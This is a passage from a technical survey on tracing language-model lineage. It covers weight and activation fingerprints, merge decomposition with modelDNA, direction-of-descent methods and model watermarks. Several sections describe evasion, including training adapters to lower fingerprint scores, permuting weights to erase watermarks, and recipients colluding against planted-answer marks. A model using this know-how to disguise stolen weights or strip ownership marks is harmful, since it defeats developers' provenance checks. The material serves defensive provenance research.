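Pruning individual weights does less damage than the number of deleted weights suggests, because the usual method removes the smallest ones. If the weights follow a normal distribution, deleting the smallest 85% still leaves about 56% of their total squared size. By the same reasoning as for further training, the centred signature score should then be about 0.56. Thakur and Khoury's lowest score at this level of pruning, in small MLPs, was 0.58, and the highest score for an unrelated model in that benchmark was 0.20. In their GPT-2-type models, pruning up to 70% of the weights never lowered the score below 0.855.

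Derivatives are harder to trace when whole layers or residual coordinates have been removed, because the matrices no longer have the same shape. Thakur and Khoury's method rejects such pairs of models as incompatible. Researchers made the Sheared-LLaMA models by pruning Llama 2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters, and a direct comparison of their weights with those of Llama 2-7B gave similarities of only 0.02 to 0.03.

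AWM works well on most pruned models but nearly fails on Llama 3.2-1B, which had a Z-score of 12. The next lowest score among all 60 derivatives was 106, for Llama 3.2-3B. The narrower residual stream cannot fully explain the low score, because Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B's is also half as wide as its parent's, and that model scored 298. Training after pruning is a more likely cause. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B's score fell from 318 to 298 after further pretraining.

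Zhu and colleagues traced pruned models layer by layer with their robust test. The test compares activations, so the models' residual streams need not have the same width.

| Pruned model | Parent | Layers matched to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama 2-7B | 32 of 32 |
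| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2-7B | 23 of 24 |

The matches show how the developers pruned each model. To make Llama 3.2-3B, Meta apparently removed the evenly spaced layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. Minitron kept the parent's first 15 layers and its last. In the first MLP of Llama 3.2-3B, the 8,192 hidden units correspond to units spread across all 14,336 in the parent, so Meta did not simply keep the first 8,192.

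This test's weakest result on a pruned model is its failure to match layers 12, 13 and 14 of Llama 3.2-1B. The layers before them match every third layer of the parent, up to layer 21, and the two after them match layers 31 and 32. If the spacing continued, the three unmatched layers came from layers 24, 27 and 30. The pattern suggests that these layers were also inherited and the test missed them, and Zhang and Goldstein's MDIR did identify a parent for all 16 layers.

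Published scores for activation methods on pruned models are less consistent. For a chat-tuned version of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, Tang and colleagues report a REEF similarity of 0.42 with Llama 2-7B, while Zhang and colleagues' *AttnDiff* paper reports 0.97. Tang and colleagues also give the chat-tuned Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B a TrFP score of 0.9996, although the pruned model it was tuned from scored only 0.91. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have made a pruned model nearly identical to the original again, so the 0.9996 is probably a mistake. TrFP's other scores for pruned models are between 0.88 and 0.91, well above its average of 0.25 for unrelated pairs.

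### Conversion to a mixture of experts

A developer can upcycle an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying each MLP several times and then training the copies, called experts, until they differ.

AWM compares only the embedding, query and key matrices, which this conversion does not alter, so its lower scores must come from the training that follows. Its lowest Z-score was 150, for a model built from MiniCPM-2B. Mixtral, which the benchmark lists as a derivative of Mistral-7B, scored 239. HuRef's lowest score was 4.0, for Qwen1.5-MoE. A method that compares MLPs would have to test each expert separately against the original.

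Developers can also add new layers or widen the existing MLPs before training further, which Liu and colleagues call weight repackaging. The inherited weights then make up a smaller share of the model, so an examiner should look for matches layer by layer instead of relying on an average.

### Replacing whole layers

Someone could also throw away an inherited layer and train a replacement from random weights. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing one MLP in vicuna-7b-v1.5 with a randomly initialized one twice as wide. They trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers and compared every retrained MLP with the corresponding one in Llama 2-7B.

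The robust test still found a relation in all 32 layers. The evidence was weakest for layer 31, with a p-value of about $10^{-26}$, while the p-values for the other layers were between $10^{-614}$ and $10^{-174}$. The new MLP in layer 31 also imitated the old one poorly, with a final training error of 2.3, compared with at most 0.012 for any other layer.

This result is surprising because the new MLPs had inherited no weights. Training a new MLP to reproduce the original's outputs apparently led it to learn many of the same hidden units, in a different order. The robust test can therefore detect close imitation of a layer as well as inheritance. Its conclusion about Vicuna was still correct, since the other 31 MLPs and all the attention layers came from Llama 2-7B.

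Zhu and colleagues did not replace all the MLPs at once. If someone rebuilt every layer of a model in this way, the test might report a relation even though no weights had been copied from one model to the other. The result would then be evidence that the developer had used the reference model's internal activations, but not that the developer's model descended from it.

### What evasion costs

Someone who knows how a fingerprint works can train a model specifically to lower the model's score on it. Some researchers have written whole papers on defeating fingerprints, but the figures here come from the fingerprints' own developers, who may not have looked for the easiest attack.

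Thakur and Khoury altered the weights of small 24-layer MLPs to reduce the centred signature score, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs. Varying the penalty gives a cost curve:

| Penalty for changing outputs | Final score | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.91 or higher | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| None | 0.053 | 39.5 |

An independent model trained on the same task scored 0.084. Lowering the score to that level increased the loss by 1.5%, and getting reliably below it raised the loss by 12%. With no penalty, the score hardly fell any further and the model became useless.

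The 1.5% figure could be too high or too low for a real language model. The threshold of 0.084 comes from a single independent model, and in Thakur and Khoury's similar MLP benchmark the highest unrelated score was 0.20. If an evader only had to bring the score down to 0.20, the figure would presumably be smaller. But in models the size of Llama 2-7B, unrelated scores are at most about 0.0004, so an evader would have to remove almost all the similarity. Nobody has published a figure for this.

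Whether an evader can defeat a fingerprint based on activations depends on whether they know the examiner's prompts. Tang and colleagues trained adapters for Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to lower their TrFP scores on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. The owner's private prompts came from ToxiGen, a data set about toxic language. Within 1,000 training steps, the score on the evader's prompts fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, but the score on the private prompts stayed above the threshold of 0.5. Strengthening the attack soon brought little further reduction in the private score and damaged the model more. For Falcon3-7B, this happened when the attack's strength was doubled from 5 to 10, which caused a large loss of performance.

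In *AttnDiff*, Zhang and colleagues tested a related pair of Gemma-2 models after leaking between 12 and 48 of 60 prompt pairs to the evader, who trained for 96 steps in each case. With 12 leaked pairs, similarity fell from 0.992 to 0.738 on those pairs. With more leaked pairs it fell less, to between 0.917 and 0.964, perhaps because the evader had to spread the same amount of training over more prompts. On a fresh set of 60 pairs, similarity never dropped below 0.988.

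The altered Gemma-2 models predicted text better than the original because the attack included ordinary training. It is fairer to judge the damage from evasion against models that had only the ordinary training, and the altered models' perplexity was about 10 to 20% higher than theirs. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot with one pair of models and a fixed budget.

An examiner should therefore keep some prompts in reserve, drawn from sources that the suspect model's developer could not easily guess. Using several kinds of fingerprint should also help. Each of these attacks targeted one score, and none of the papers reports whether the altered model would also have evaded the other methods. A model trained to lower its TrFP score on known prompts might still have weights very close to its parent's.

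### Why distillation is the limit

No weight-based test can trace a distilled model to its teacher if the student started from fresh random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which are the same for every equivalent arrangement of the teacher's weights.

The available experiment is consistent with this. Thakur and Khoury's distilled GPT-2-type students had an average score of 0.002 against their teachers, compared with 0.003 for independent models. But this was a mild test, because the students agreed with their teachers on the most likely next token only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. Students that imitate their teachers much more closely would provide a harder test.

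Distillation takes far more computation than scrambling. Rotating the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly $5.5\times10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, or a few seconds on one graphics card, and requires no data. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and running a teacher of the same size adds two more. Distilling on 100 billion tokens, 5% of what Meta used for Llama 2, would take about $5.6\times10^{21}$ operations. That is about 100 million times as many as the rotation, and the student may still be worse than its teacher.

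Developers mainly take someone else's weights to avoid paying for pretraining, and distilling into fresh weights gives up much of that saving. Starting the student from some of the teacher's layers reduces the cost, but a weight test can then detect the inheritance, as Zhu and colleagues' robust test did for distilgpt2.

### Combinations that nobody has tested at scale

Published tests usually examine scrambling and heavy retraining separately. Thakur and Khoury fine-tuned scrambled models only briefly and on a small scale, and Zhu and colleagues rotated models that had already finished training. No one has published a test of a large model that was rotated and then trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

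The algebra gives some reason for optimism. Suppose that a scrambler folds the gains of a model and replaces a matrix $W$ with $WR^\top$, and that further training then adds a change $\Delta$. The result is

$$WR^\top+\Delta=(W+\Delta R)R^\top$$

A rotation does not change the size of a matrix, so $\Delta R$ is as large as $\Delta$. If the examiner knew $R$ and undid it, the suspect would differ from the reference only by the training change. An invariant that survives the rotation and a training change of that size separately should therefore survive them together. Alignment methods rely on the embedding to estimate $R$, so it is uncertain how well they work when training has also altered the embedding.

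A model that has been rotated and then pruned could be harder to trace. Each coordinate of the rotated stream is a mixture of the original ones, so the coordinates left after pruning have no simple correspondence to the parent's. *SliceGPT* already compresses models this way. AWM's column matching would not work on such a model, and no published test shows how well the other methods would do if its developer then trained it on trillions of tokens. Researchers have also not tested the methods on scrambled mixture-of-experts models after long training, or on models with every MLP retrained.

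## Merged models and the direction of descent

A high similarity score shows that two models are related, but not which came first or how much each parent contributed to a merge. Liu and colleagues report that EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese mathematics model, is a weighted average of three models with the same architecture: Shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7b-1.1 and Abel-7b-002. Zhang and colleagues compared the merge with each parent and found cosine similarities between the weights of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989, and AttnDiff scores of 0.973, 0.956 and 0.9996, in that order. The closest parent is therefore Shisa-gamma by cosine similarity but Abel by AttnDiff. All three parents are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so most of the similarity comes from their common base. Another Mistral fine-tune that contributed nothing to the merge would probably score about as high.

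Similarity is also a poor guide to each parent's share of a merge when the parents are unrelated. In a small experiment, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* averaged pairs of independent image models in equal parts and fine-tuned the results. One merge had a cosine similarity of 0.976 to one parent and 0.192 to the other. These figures imply that the first parent's weights were about five times as large as the second's, so they dominated the average. For every merge, the two models with the highest similarity were still its parents.

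### A fingerprint that averages with the weights

An examiner can recover the shares if the fingerprint $f$ is linear in the weights. For a merge of models $A$ and $B$ in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3,

$$f(0.7W_A+0.3W_B)=0.7f(W_A)+0.3f(W_B)$$

The simplest linear fingerprint is a list of the weights at certain fixed positions. Suppose that four such positions hold these values:

| Model | Weights at the four positions |
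|---|---|
| Parent $A$ | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40 |
| Parent $B$ | 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Merge | 0.47, −0.11, 0.16, 0.34 |

To find the share of $A$, the examiner subtracts $B$ from both $A$ and the merge. This gives (0.10, −0.30, −0.20, 0.20) for $A$ and (0.07, −0.21, −0.14, 0.14) for the merge. Each number in the second list is 0.7 times the corresponding number in the first, so the share of $A$ is 0.7. Real merges don't fit perfectly, so the examiner uses least squares to find the shares with the smallest total squared error.

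The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base, and their raw weights are so alike, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, that many different combinations fit the merged model almost equally well. To tell these combinations apart, the examiner can subtract one model from all the others if the parents' shares must sum to 1. This removes the common base and leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made.

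Products of matrices do not average in this way. Suppose $D$ and $U$ are the single numbers 2 and 3 in one parent and 4 and 1 in the other, and the merge weights the parents 0.7 and 0.3. The parents' products are 6 and 4, with a weighted average of 5.4, but the merged matrices are 2.6 and 2.4, with a product of 6.24. The error is proportional to the difference between the parents' $D$ matrices times the difference between their $U$ matrices. For two light fine-tunes of one base, both differences are small, so the error is much smaller than either. Products in which the scrambling cancels might therefore give each parent's approximate share, but no published test has tried this.

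### How modelDNA works

Bin Adil and Aamir built merge decomposition into modelDNA, which they released in July 2026. The tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of downloading the whole file, and takes about two minutes. It uses each matrix's role, layer and size, together with a fixed seed, to choose which weights to read, so it samples the same positions in any two models whose matrices have the same shapes. Each matrix's sample consists of 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights.

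The tool combines four kinds of signal. The last column of the table follows from how the tool computes each one.

| Signal | What modelDNA records | Effect of reordering the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Standard deviation of each attention and MLP matrix, layer by layer | Almost none |
| Vectors | RMSNorm gains and biases | Entries move if the scrambler reorders the coordinates they belong to |
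| Samples | Weights at the fixed positions | Similarity largely disappears |
| Spectra | The 32 largest singular values of matrices in some layers | None if the tool reads whole matrices |

A logistic model turns the four similarities into a probability. If a signal is missing, the tool fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence does not count as evidence of descent. The tool then returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage (for heavier retraining), likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. A positive verdict requires a probability of at least 0.90, and values between 0.50 and 0.90 count as unresolved.

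Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 derivatives against eight candidate parents. The tool ranked the true parent first each time, with probabilities of at least 0.94. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the unresolved range as empty in this test, but the highest probability for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which falls within that range. The tool would have returned an unresolved verdict for that pair rather than a false match. It failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to Mistral-7B because it does not yet align models with different numbers of layers.

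They also published an inferred family graph of 55 models, with 116 links drawn from 475 comparisons. They give no accuracy figure for the graph as a whole.

The tool returns a "likely merge" verdict only when a model matches parents from two different families, but most successful merges combine models from the same family. An examiner who suspects a merge therefore has to name the candidate parents and run the decomposition separately.

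### Recovering published recipes

Two merges with published recipes provide the best test of the decomposition. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral fine-tunes by slerp, which interpolates along an arc but is almost the same as averaging when the parents are this close. Its developer varied the proportions by layer, in opposite directions for attention and the MLPs. The tool's overall estimate of 64.4% and 35.6% does not show this pattern, but its layer-by-layer estimates correlated with the published proportions at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLPs. The MLP estimate was wrong only in the first layer, where the parents were nearly identical and no method could have determined their shares.

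Monarch-7B combines three parents by a method that randomly discards some of each parent's changes and resolves conflicts between the rest.

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published share | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Recovered share | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

Despite these accurate estimates, modelDNA classified the result as ambiguous. It reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves, and for Monarch-7B the mixture removed 21.9%. The threshold keeps ordinary fine-tunes from being mistaken for merges, because adding an irrelevant second parent can remove about 25% of the error by chance.

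The answer also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and when the list included Monarch-7B, the tool gave it a share of 1.000. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, one of them received a share of 0.44. That share reflected common ancestry rather than the proportions of a merge, and the tool correctly did not classify the model as a merge.

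### Scrambling before and after a merge

A permutation defeats a comparison at fixed positions because it puts different weights in those positions. If a scrambler swaps the first two weights of the merge in the small example, least squares gives parent $A$ a share of −0.59 and parent $B$ a share of 1.59. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that permutation or rotation defeats the first three signals and leaves only the spectra, but they report no test of this. The first signal in fact survives permutation, since reordering a matrix does not change its standard deviation. The spectra are less robust than they suggest. In its fast mode, modelDNA uses a band of only 192 rows, and reordering the rows changes which ones fall in the band. Rescaling would change the singular values even if the tool read the whole matrix.

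They did undo one known permutation, the row reordering that the usual GGUF converter introduces. They then compared a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got a sample similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. An examiner who doesn't know the permutation has to estimate it first, which requires the full file because the weights from one block may be scattered across the matrix.

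Scrambling normally comes after merging, because averaging works only if the parents use the same coordinates. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) explains that fine-tunes of one base usually stay in the same low-error region of weight space, so their average works well too. Moving one parent out of that region breaks the merge. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, did this to protect a model by applying invertible matrices inside its attention heads. The protected model behaved as before, but merging it with another model reduced performance by more than 95% in most cases.

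Someone could align a scrambled parent with the others before merging. Wang and colleagues report that reversing an earlier defence, which permutes the MLPs, can restore up to 95% of the lost performance, but that alignment recovered only about 5% against their own defence. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that, for most architectures and data sets, it is hard to find permutations that allow separately trained models to be averaged without loss.

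If the model was scrambled after the merge, the examiner needs to align it with only one parent, or with the parents' common base, before estimating how much each parent contributed, because the parents have the same coordinates. However, the reference model may itself be scrambled, because some developers now scramble their releases to protect them from merging. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that this protection requires the full set of weights, so a developer who publishes only an adapter can't use it.

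### Finding the direction with a third model

The linear relation alone does not show which model is the merge. If $M = 0.7A + 0.3B$, then $A \approx 1.43M - 0.43B$. $M$ is the more natural candidate because both coefficients in its equation are positive, but some merging methods deliberately subtract one model's changes, so $A$ could be the merge instead.

For ordinary fine-tunes, *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines which of two models is the parent by adding a third model from the same family, the witness. The method relies on independent fine-tunes of one parent moving its weights in nearly unrelated directions. Suppose that each model has only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), the child at (3, 0) and the witness, another child, at (0, 3). From the parent, the directions to the other two models are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From the child, the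 direction to the witness points partly back towards the parent, so the cosine is 0.71. The method chooses the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

In general, let $\rho$ be the cosine between the changes that produced the child and the witness, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The two cosines are

$$C_{\text{parent}}=\rho,\qquad C_{\text{child}}=\frac{\lambda-\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+1-2\lambda\rho}}$$

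The child has the higher value exactly when $\rho<\lambda/2$. In the models that Li and colleagues tested, $C_{\text{parent}}$ averaged 0.02 and $C_{\text{child}}$ averaged 0.55.

The evaluation used 176 language models in 16 families, with 160 parent–child pairs. A single witness gave the right direction in 1,469 of 1,542 trials, or 95.3%. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of change in each matrix identified the original model in all 16 families. The correct answers came from model cards, so they depend partly on developers' statements.

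The method can fail if the witness moved much further than the child or in a similar direction, and it fails if the witness descends from the child. Moving the witness in the example to (3, 3) gives a cosine of 0.71 at the parent and 0 at the child, which reverses the answer. Such witnesses may explain some of the recorded errors. The changes in OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT and OpenThinker-Agent-v1 had a cosine of 0.9985, and their names suggest that one is a later stage of the other, but the test treats both as direct children of one base. An examiner should use several witnesses and check whether they agree.

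Li and colleagues also merged pairs of related models and tested whether the method placed the merged model below the family's original model. It did so in 96 to 97% of trials with one witness, but it cannot identify which models were merged.

### Recovering whole family trees

MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstructs a whole tree at once. It first groups the models by the distance between their weights. Within each group, it scores every possible parent–child link by that distance and adds a penalty if the link seems to point the wrong way. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score.

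The penalty depends on kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. The researchers found that kurtosis usually rises during general pretraining and falls during specialised fine-tuning. A fine-tune should therefore have lower kurtosis than its parent, but the examiner has to know which kind of training was used.

The main tests used four collections of 105 image models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. MoTHer recovered every link in one collection, 96% and 94% in two others, and 83% or 90% in the last (the paper gives both figures). It also recovered the published history of five Stable Diffusion models, getting one link wrong.

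It did much worse on public language models. Li and colleagues found that kurtosis gave the right direction for only 74.4% of their pairs, and that MoTHer identified the original model in only three of the 16 families. Neural Phylogeny, an earlier method, includes a simpler rule that treats the model with the smaller weights as the parent. That rule got 76.9% of directions right and also found three original models.

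### Family trees from likelihoods

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) presents TRACE, a method that recovers the direction of descent without examining the weights. It needs only log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's training answers, and descendants tend to inherit the increase.

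For two models $f$ and $m$, let $\delta_\tau(f\to m)$ be the average increase per token on task $\tau$ when moving from $f$ to $m$. With $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ as the two highest values across all tasks and $\delta_{\min}$ as the lowest, the score for $f$ being the parent of $m$ is

$$s(f\to m)=\delta_{(1)}-\max(\delta_{(2)},|\delta_{\min}|)$$

Suppose a developer trains a base model on mathematics, which raises the log-likelihood of mathematics answers by 0.8. The developer then trains the resulting model on translation, which raises the log-likelihood of translation answers by 0.5.

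| Proposed link | Change on mathematics | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model → translation model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base → translation model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Translation model → mathematics model | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The true parent has the highest score because the child differs from it by only one task. TRACE-Edge chooses the tree with the highest total score. A second version, TRACE-Set, estimates which tasks each model has learned and searches for a parent that has learned all but one of the child's tasks.

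The researchers built 25 small trees from Llama and Qwen models. Their method requires knowing every task used for fine-tuning, and works best with the actual training examples. In the main tests, they also supplied the original model. The table compares TRACE with the other methods, but the methods address problems of different difficulty. Witness overlap identifies which model is the parent in a known parent-child pair, while MoTHer and TRACE identify each model's parent from the whole tree.

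| Method | Test set | Accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness overlap, one witness | 160 pairs of language models | 95.3% | 50% |
| MoTHer's kurtosis rule | The same 160 pairs | 74.4% | 50% |
| MoTHer | Four collections of 105 image models | 83% to 100% | About 5% |
| TRACE-Edge, training examples | 25 trees of 7 or 9 language models | 74.0% | 13% to 17% |
| TRACE-Set, training examples | The same 25 trees | 83.7% | 13% to 17% |
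| TRACE-Edge, new examples | The same 25 trees | 55.8% | 13% to 17% |
| TRACE-Set, new examples | The same 25 trees | 50.0% | 13% to 17% |

An examiner who has the weights should not rely on likelihoods alone. On the same trees, Ogawa and colleagues used distances between weights to recover every link, but not its direction. TRACE also assumes that each model has one parent, so it does not cover merges.

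### Direction when a model has been scrambled

Function-preserving changes do not affect likelihoods, apart from rounding, so TRACE does not need the models' weights to be aligned. Methods based on weight differences do need alignment, because if someone has permuted one model, the difference between its weights and another's comes mostly from the permutation, which changes the weights far more than fine-tuning does.

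This can make witness overlap give a clear but wrong answer. If only the parent is scrambled, the child and the witness are both far from it in almost the same direction, so the cosine measured from the parent is close to 1. From the child, the direction to the parent is nearly unrelated to the direction to the witness, so the cosine is close to 0. The method therefore identifies the child as the parent. If only the child is scrambled, the method gives the right answer, but because of the scrambling rather than the descent. If only the witness is scrambled, both cosines are close to 0 and provide little information.

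This is a derivation, but an experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. When they quantized only the child in each comparison, accuracy with one witness rose from 94.0% to 99.25%. Both differences measured from the child included the rounding error, which made them more alike. By the same reasoning, quantizing only the parent should make the method less accurate.

MoTHer may place a permuted model in a separate tree because the model's weights are far from its relatives'. Permutation leaves kurtosis unchanged, but rotation lowers it by spreading out extreme values, which can make a rotated parent look like a descendant.

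An examiner should therefore align every model with a common reference before taking differences, for example by the matching that Zeng and colleagues use. A correct alignment reverses a permutation exactly, but an estimated rotation leaves a small error in every difference involving the realigned model, which again makes that model look like a child. To check for this, the examiner can rotate and realign the other model and see whether the inferred direction of descent changes.

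## Marks added before a model is released

A watermark, unlike a fingerprint, is a mark the developer adds to a model before release. It can record things that a fingerprint can't, such as who received a particular copy. This is useful to a developer who shares a model privately with several partners, as Mistral did before Miqu leaked. A watermark can't distinguish between people who download the same public file.

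### Arrangements that identify a copy

Changes to the weights that preserve a model's behaviour can serve as a watermark. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving each recipient a differently arranged copy of the model. All the copies behave alike, and the arrangement identifies the recipient.

For each layer, the developer draws 256 random permutations of the MLP's hidden units and keeps the list. Choosing one of the 256 stores one byte. Choosing from a second list, for the attention heads, stores another byte, so a Llama model with 32 layers can hold a 64-byte identifier. To read the identifier from a leaked copy, the developer applies each listed permutation to the original weights and notes which result is closest to the leaked weights. The developer then compares the recovered bytes with the identifiers issued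 to recipients.

Fernandez and colleagues marked a 7-billion-parameter model by permuting its weights, which took 3.5 seconds and no training. They recovered every byte of the mark after fine-tuning and after deleting half the weights. Even a badly damaged mark is useful, since eight correct bytes out of 64 would occur by chance only about once in 100 million cases.

A recipient who knows that the mark is stored in the order of the weights can erase it by rearranging them again. Suppose a layer has three hidden units, which have six possible orders. If the recipient shuffles them at random, all six orders are equally likely whichever one the developer chose, so the leaked file contains no information about the developer's choice. The developer can still show that the file is a copy of the model, but not who leaked it.

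A recipient may also erase the mark without meaning to, so a missing mark is not evidence of bad faith. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, advise users to shuffle the weights of any model from an untrusted source, in case they contain hidden malicious code. Their procedure moves every parameter, but in tests on Mistral-7B the most likely next token stayed the same at 98.6% or more of positions, about as often as after 8-bit quantization.

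Forgery is a more serious risk. If two recipients' identifiers differ in only one place, changing a single permutation could turn one into the other, and the developer would blame the wrong recipient.

### Repairing a damaged mark

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, address both erasure and forgery by storing the identifier with redundancy. They use a Reed–Solomon code, which works by treating a message as a formula. For example, the message (3, 2) gives the line $3+2x$, which has the values 5, 7, 9 and 11 at $x=1,2,3,4$. The developer stores these four values in four different places. If someone destroys two of them, the other two still determine the line and therefore the message. (Real codes use a finite set of numbers instead of ordinary arithmetic.)

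In general, the developer can recover a message of $k$ numbers from any $k$ intact places out of $n$, but only by knowing which places are damaged. With $S$ known and $E$ unnoticed errors, recovery works if

$$2E+S\le n-k$$

The method uses only a tiny fraction of the possible permutations, which makes damage easy to notice. Luan and colleagues chose settings that keep the chance of a random shuffle producing one of these permutations below 1 in 10,000.

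Llama 3.2-1B has 33 places for a permutation: the hidden units and the attention heads in each of its 16 layers, plus the residual stream. Its identifier is a single number, so the developer can recover it even if only one of the permutations is intact. Llama 3.2-3B has fewer arrangements of heads in each layer, so each place must hold a smaller number. Its identifier consists of three numbers, so the developer needs three intact places out of 57.

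The developer reads the mark by matching the original and leaked weights with an assignment algorithm instead of trying every listed permutation. This took 34 seconds for Llama 2-7B, compared with about seven minutes for the earlier method.

Luan and colleagues tested six models under quantization to as few as two bits, pruning of up to 70% of the weights, and fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens. Only one permutation was damaged in all these tests, and the code repaired it. (The paper's text places the error in Llama 3.1-8B, but its table places it in Llama 3.2-1B.)

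The marks in the two Llama 3.2 models were also attacked with random permutations. In two million trials per model, the permutations damaged as many places as the code can repair, and the identifier was recovered every time. In another two million trials per model, every place was permuted. This always erased the mark but never produced another valid identifier.

The code therefore protects well against forgery and partial scrambling, but someone can still erase the mark by permuting every layer, which takes hardly more effort than permuting most of them.

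The published method reads the order of the attention heads from $W_V$, which changes to queries and keys don't affect. But a scrambler can also change $W_V$ by mixing the values inside each head or rotating the residual stream, and Luan and colleagues tested neither. The developer could undo the rotation using the embeddings, then compare the products $W_O^hW_V^h$, in which the mixing cancels. This would recover the mark if the scrambler had not reordered the heads or hidden units.

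### Marks in the values of the weights

A mark stored in the values of the weights survives rearrangement if the developer can undo the rearrangement. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) alter the embeddings of a few randomly chosen tokens so that these embeddings, after a secret permutation, give nearly zero when multiplied by a matrix computed from the model's queries and keys.

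To read the mark, the developer restores the order of the embedding columns by comparing them with the original model's, then checks whether the secret permutation gives a result closer to zero than random permutations do. Guo and colleagues report that the mark survives permutation, scaling and invertible changes to attention, as well as fine-tuning, pruning and quantization.

If someone rotated the residual stream, matching columns would not work, and the developer would have to estimate the rotation instead. The same problem affects *SEAL* (2025), which compares a model's hidden states with secret vectors. The rotation changes the hidden states but not the secret vectors, so the comparison fails until the developer reverses the rotation.

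### Planted questions and answers

A developer can also train a model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. Scrambling the weights doesn't affect this mark, because it doesn't change the model's answers. The developer can check for the mark by asking a service those questions, without seeing the weights.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) calls these question-and-answer pairs fingerprints, though they are watermarks in the sense used here. The questions read like ordinary text so that a company hosting the model cannot easily filter them out. The answers must be rare enough to identify the model but plausible enough that learning them does it little damage.

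The method finds such answers by ranking the possible next tokens by probability. Suppose the highest probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The first two add up to 0.8, so the method skips them and picks one of the next three at random. It then trains the model to give that answer. After each training step, it moves the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values, which limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

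Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 marks into Llama 3.1-8B, about 100 times as many as earlier methods could, with little loss of performance. Inserting many marks is useful partly because later training erases some of them. When the researchers inserted 8,192 marks, over 60% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

Because the method chooses each answer at random from three candidates, an unrelated model should give the planted answer at most a third of the time on average. If the developer tests $M$ marks and claims a match when more than $m$ answers agree, the false-positive rate is at most

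$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{3}\Big)^2\right)$$

The table applies this formula to three possible tests:

| Marks tested | Claim a match above | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.00007% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 150 | 0.000006% |

If fine-tuning has erased 40% of the marks, a threshold of 60 out of 100 would miss many derivatives. Lowering the threshold to 50% makes false alarms much more likely, but testing 300 marks instead of 100 more than offsets that increase.

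Testing also uses up marks, because once a test has revealed a question, a company hosting the model can block that question or change the answer. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume, as a worst case, that each mark works only once. At 300 marks per test, 24,576 marks would be enough for 81 tests.

Recipients whose copies carry different marks can also collude by asking all their copies the same question and withholding any answer on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues show in theory and experiments that a developer needs many marks to resist such attacks. For example, suppose the developer puts each of the 24,576 marks in a random half of the copies. Five colluding recipients would still share about one mark in 32, or 768. Their copies would agree on those answers, while an innocent recipient's copy would contain only about half of the 768 marks. The developer could therefore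 identify the colluders, unless they also withheld answers on which all their copies agreed.

Xu and colleagues explain that heavy fine-tuning or repeated updates can make planted answers fade. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent. Xu and colleagues also describe ways to extract a mark, as an adapter or as the difference between two sets of weights, and add it to other models with the same base. So a planted answer can appear in a model that does not descend from the marked copy. The developer should also compare the weights if they are available.

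### Signed records

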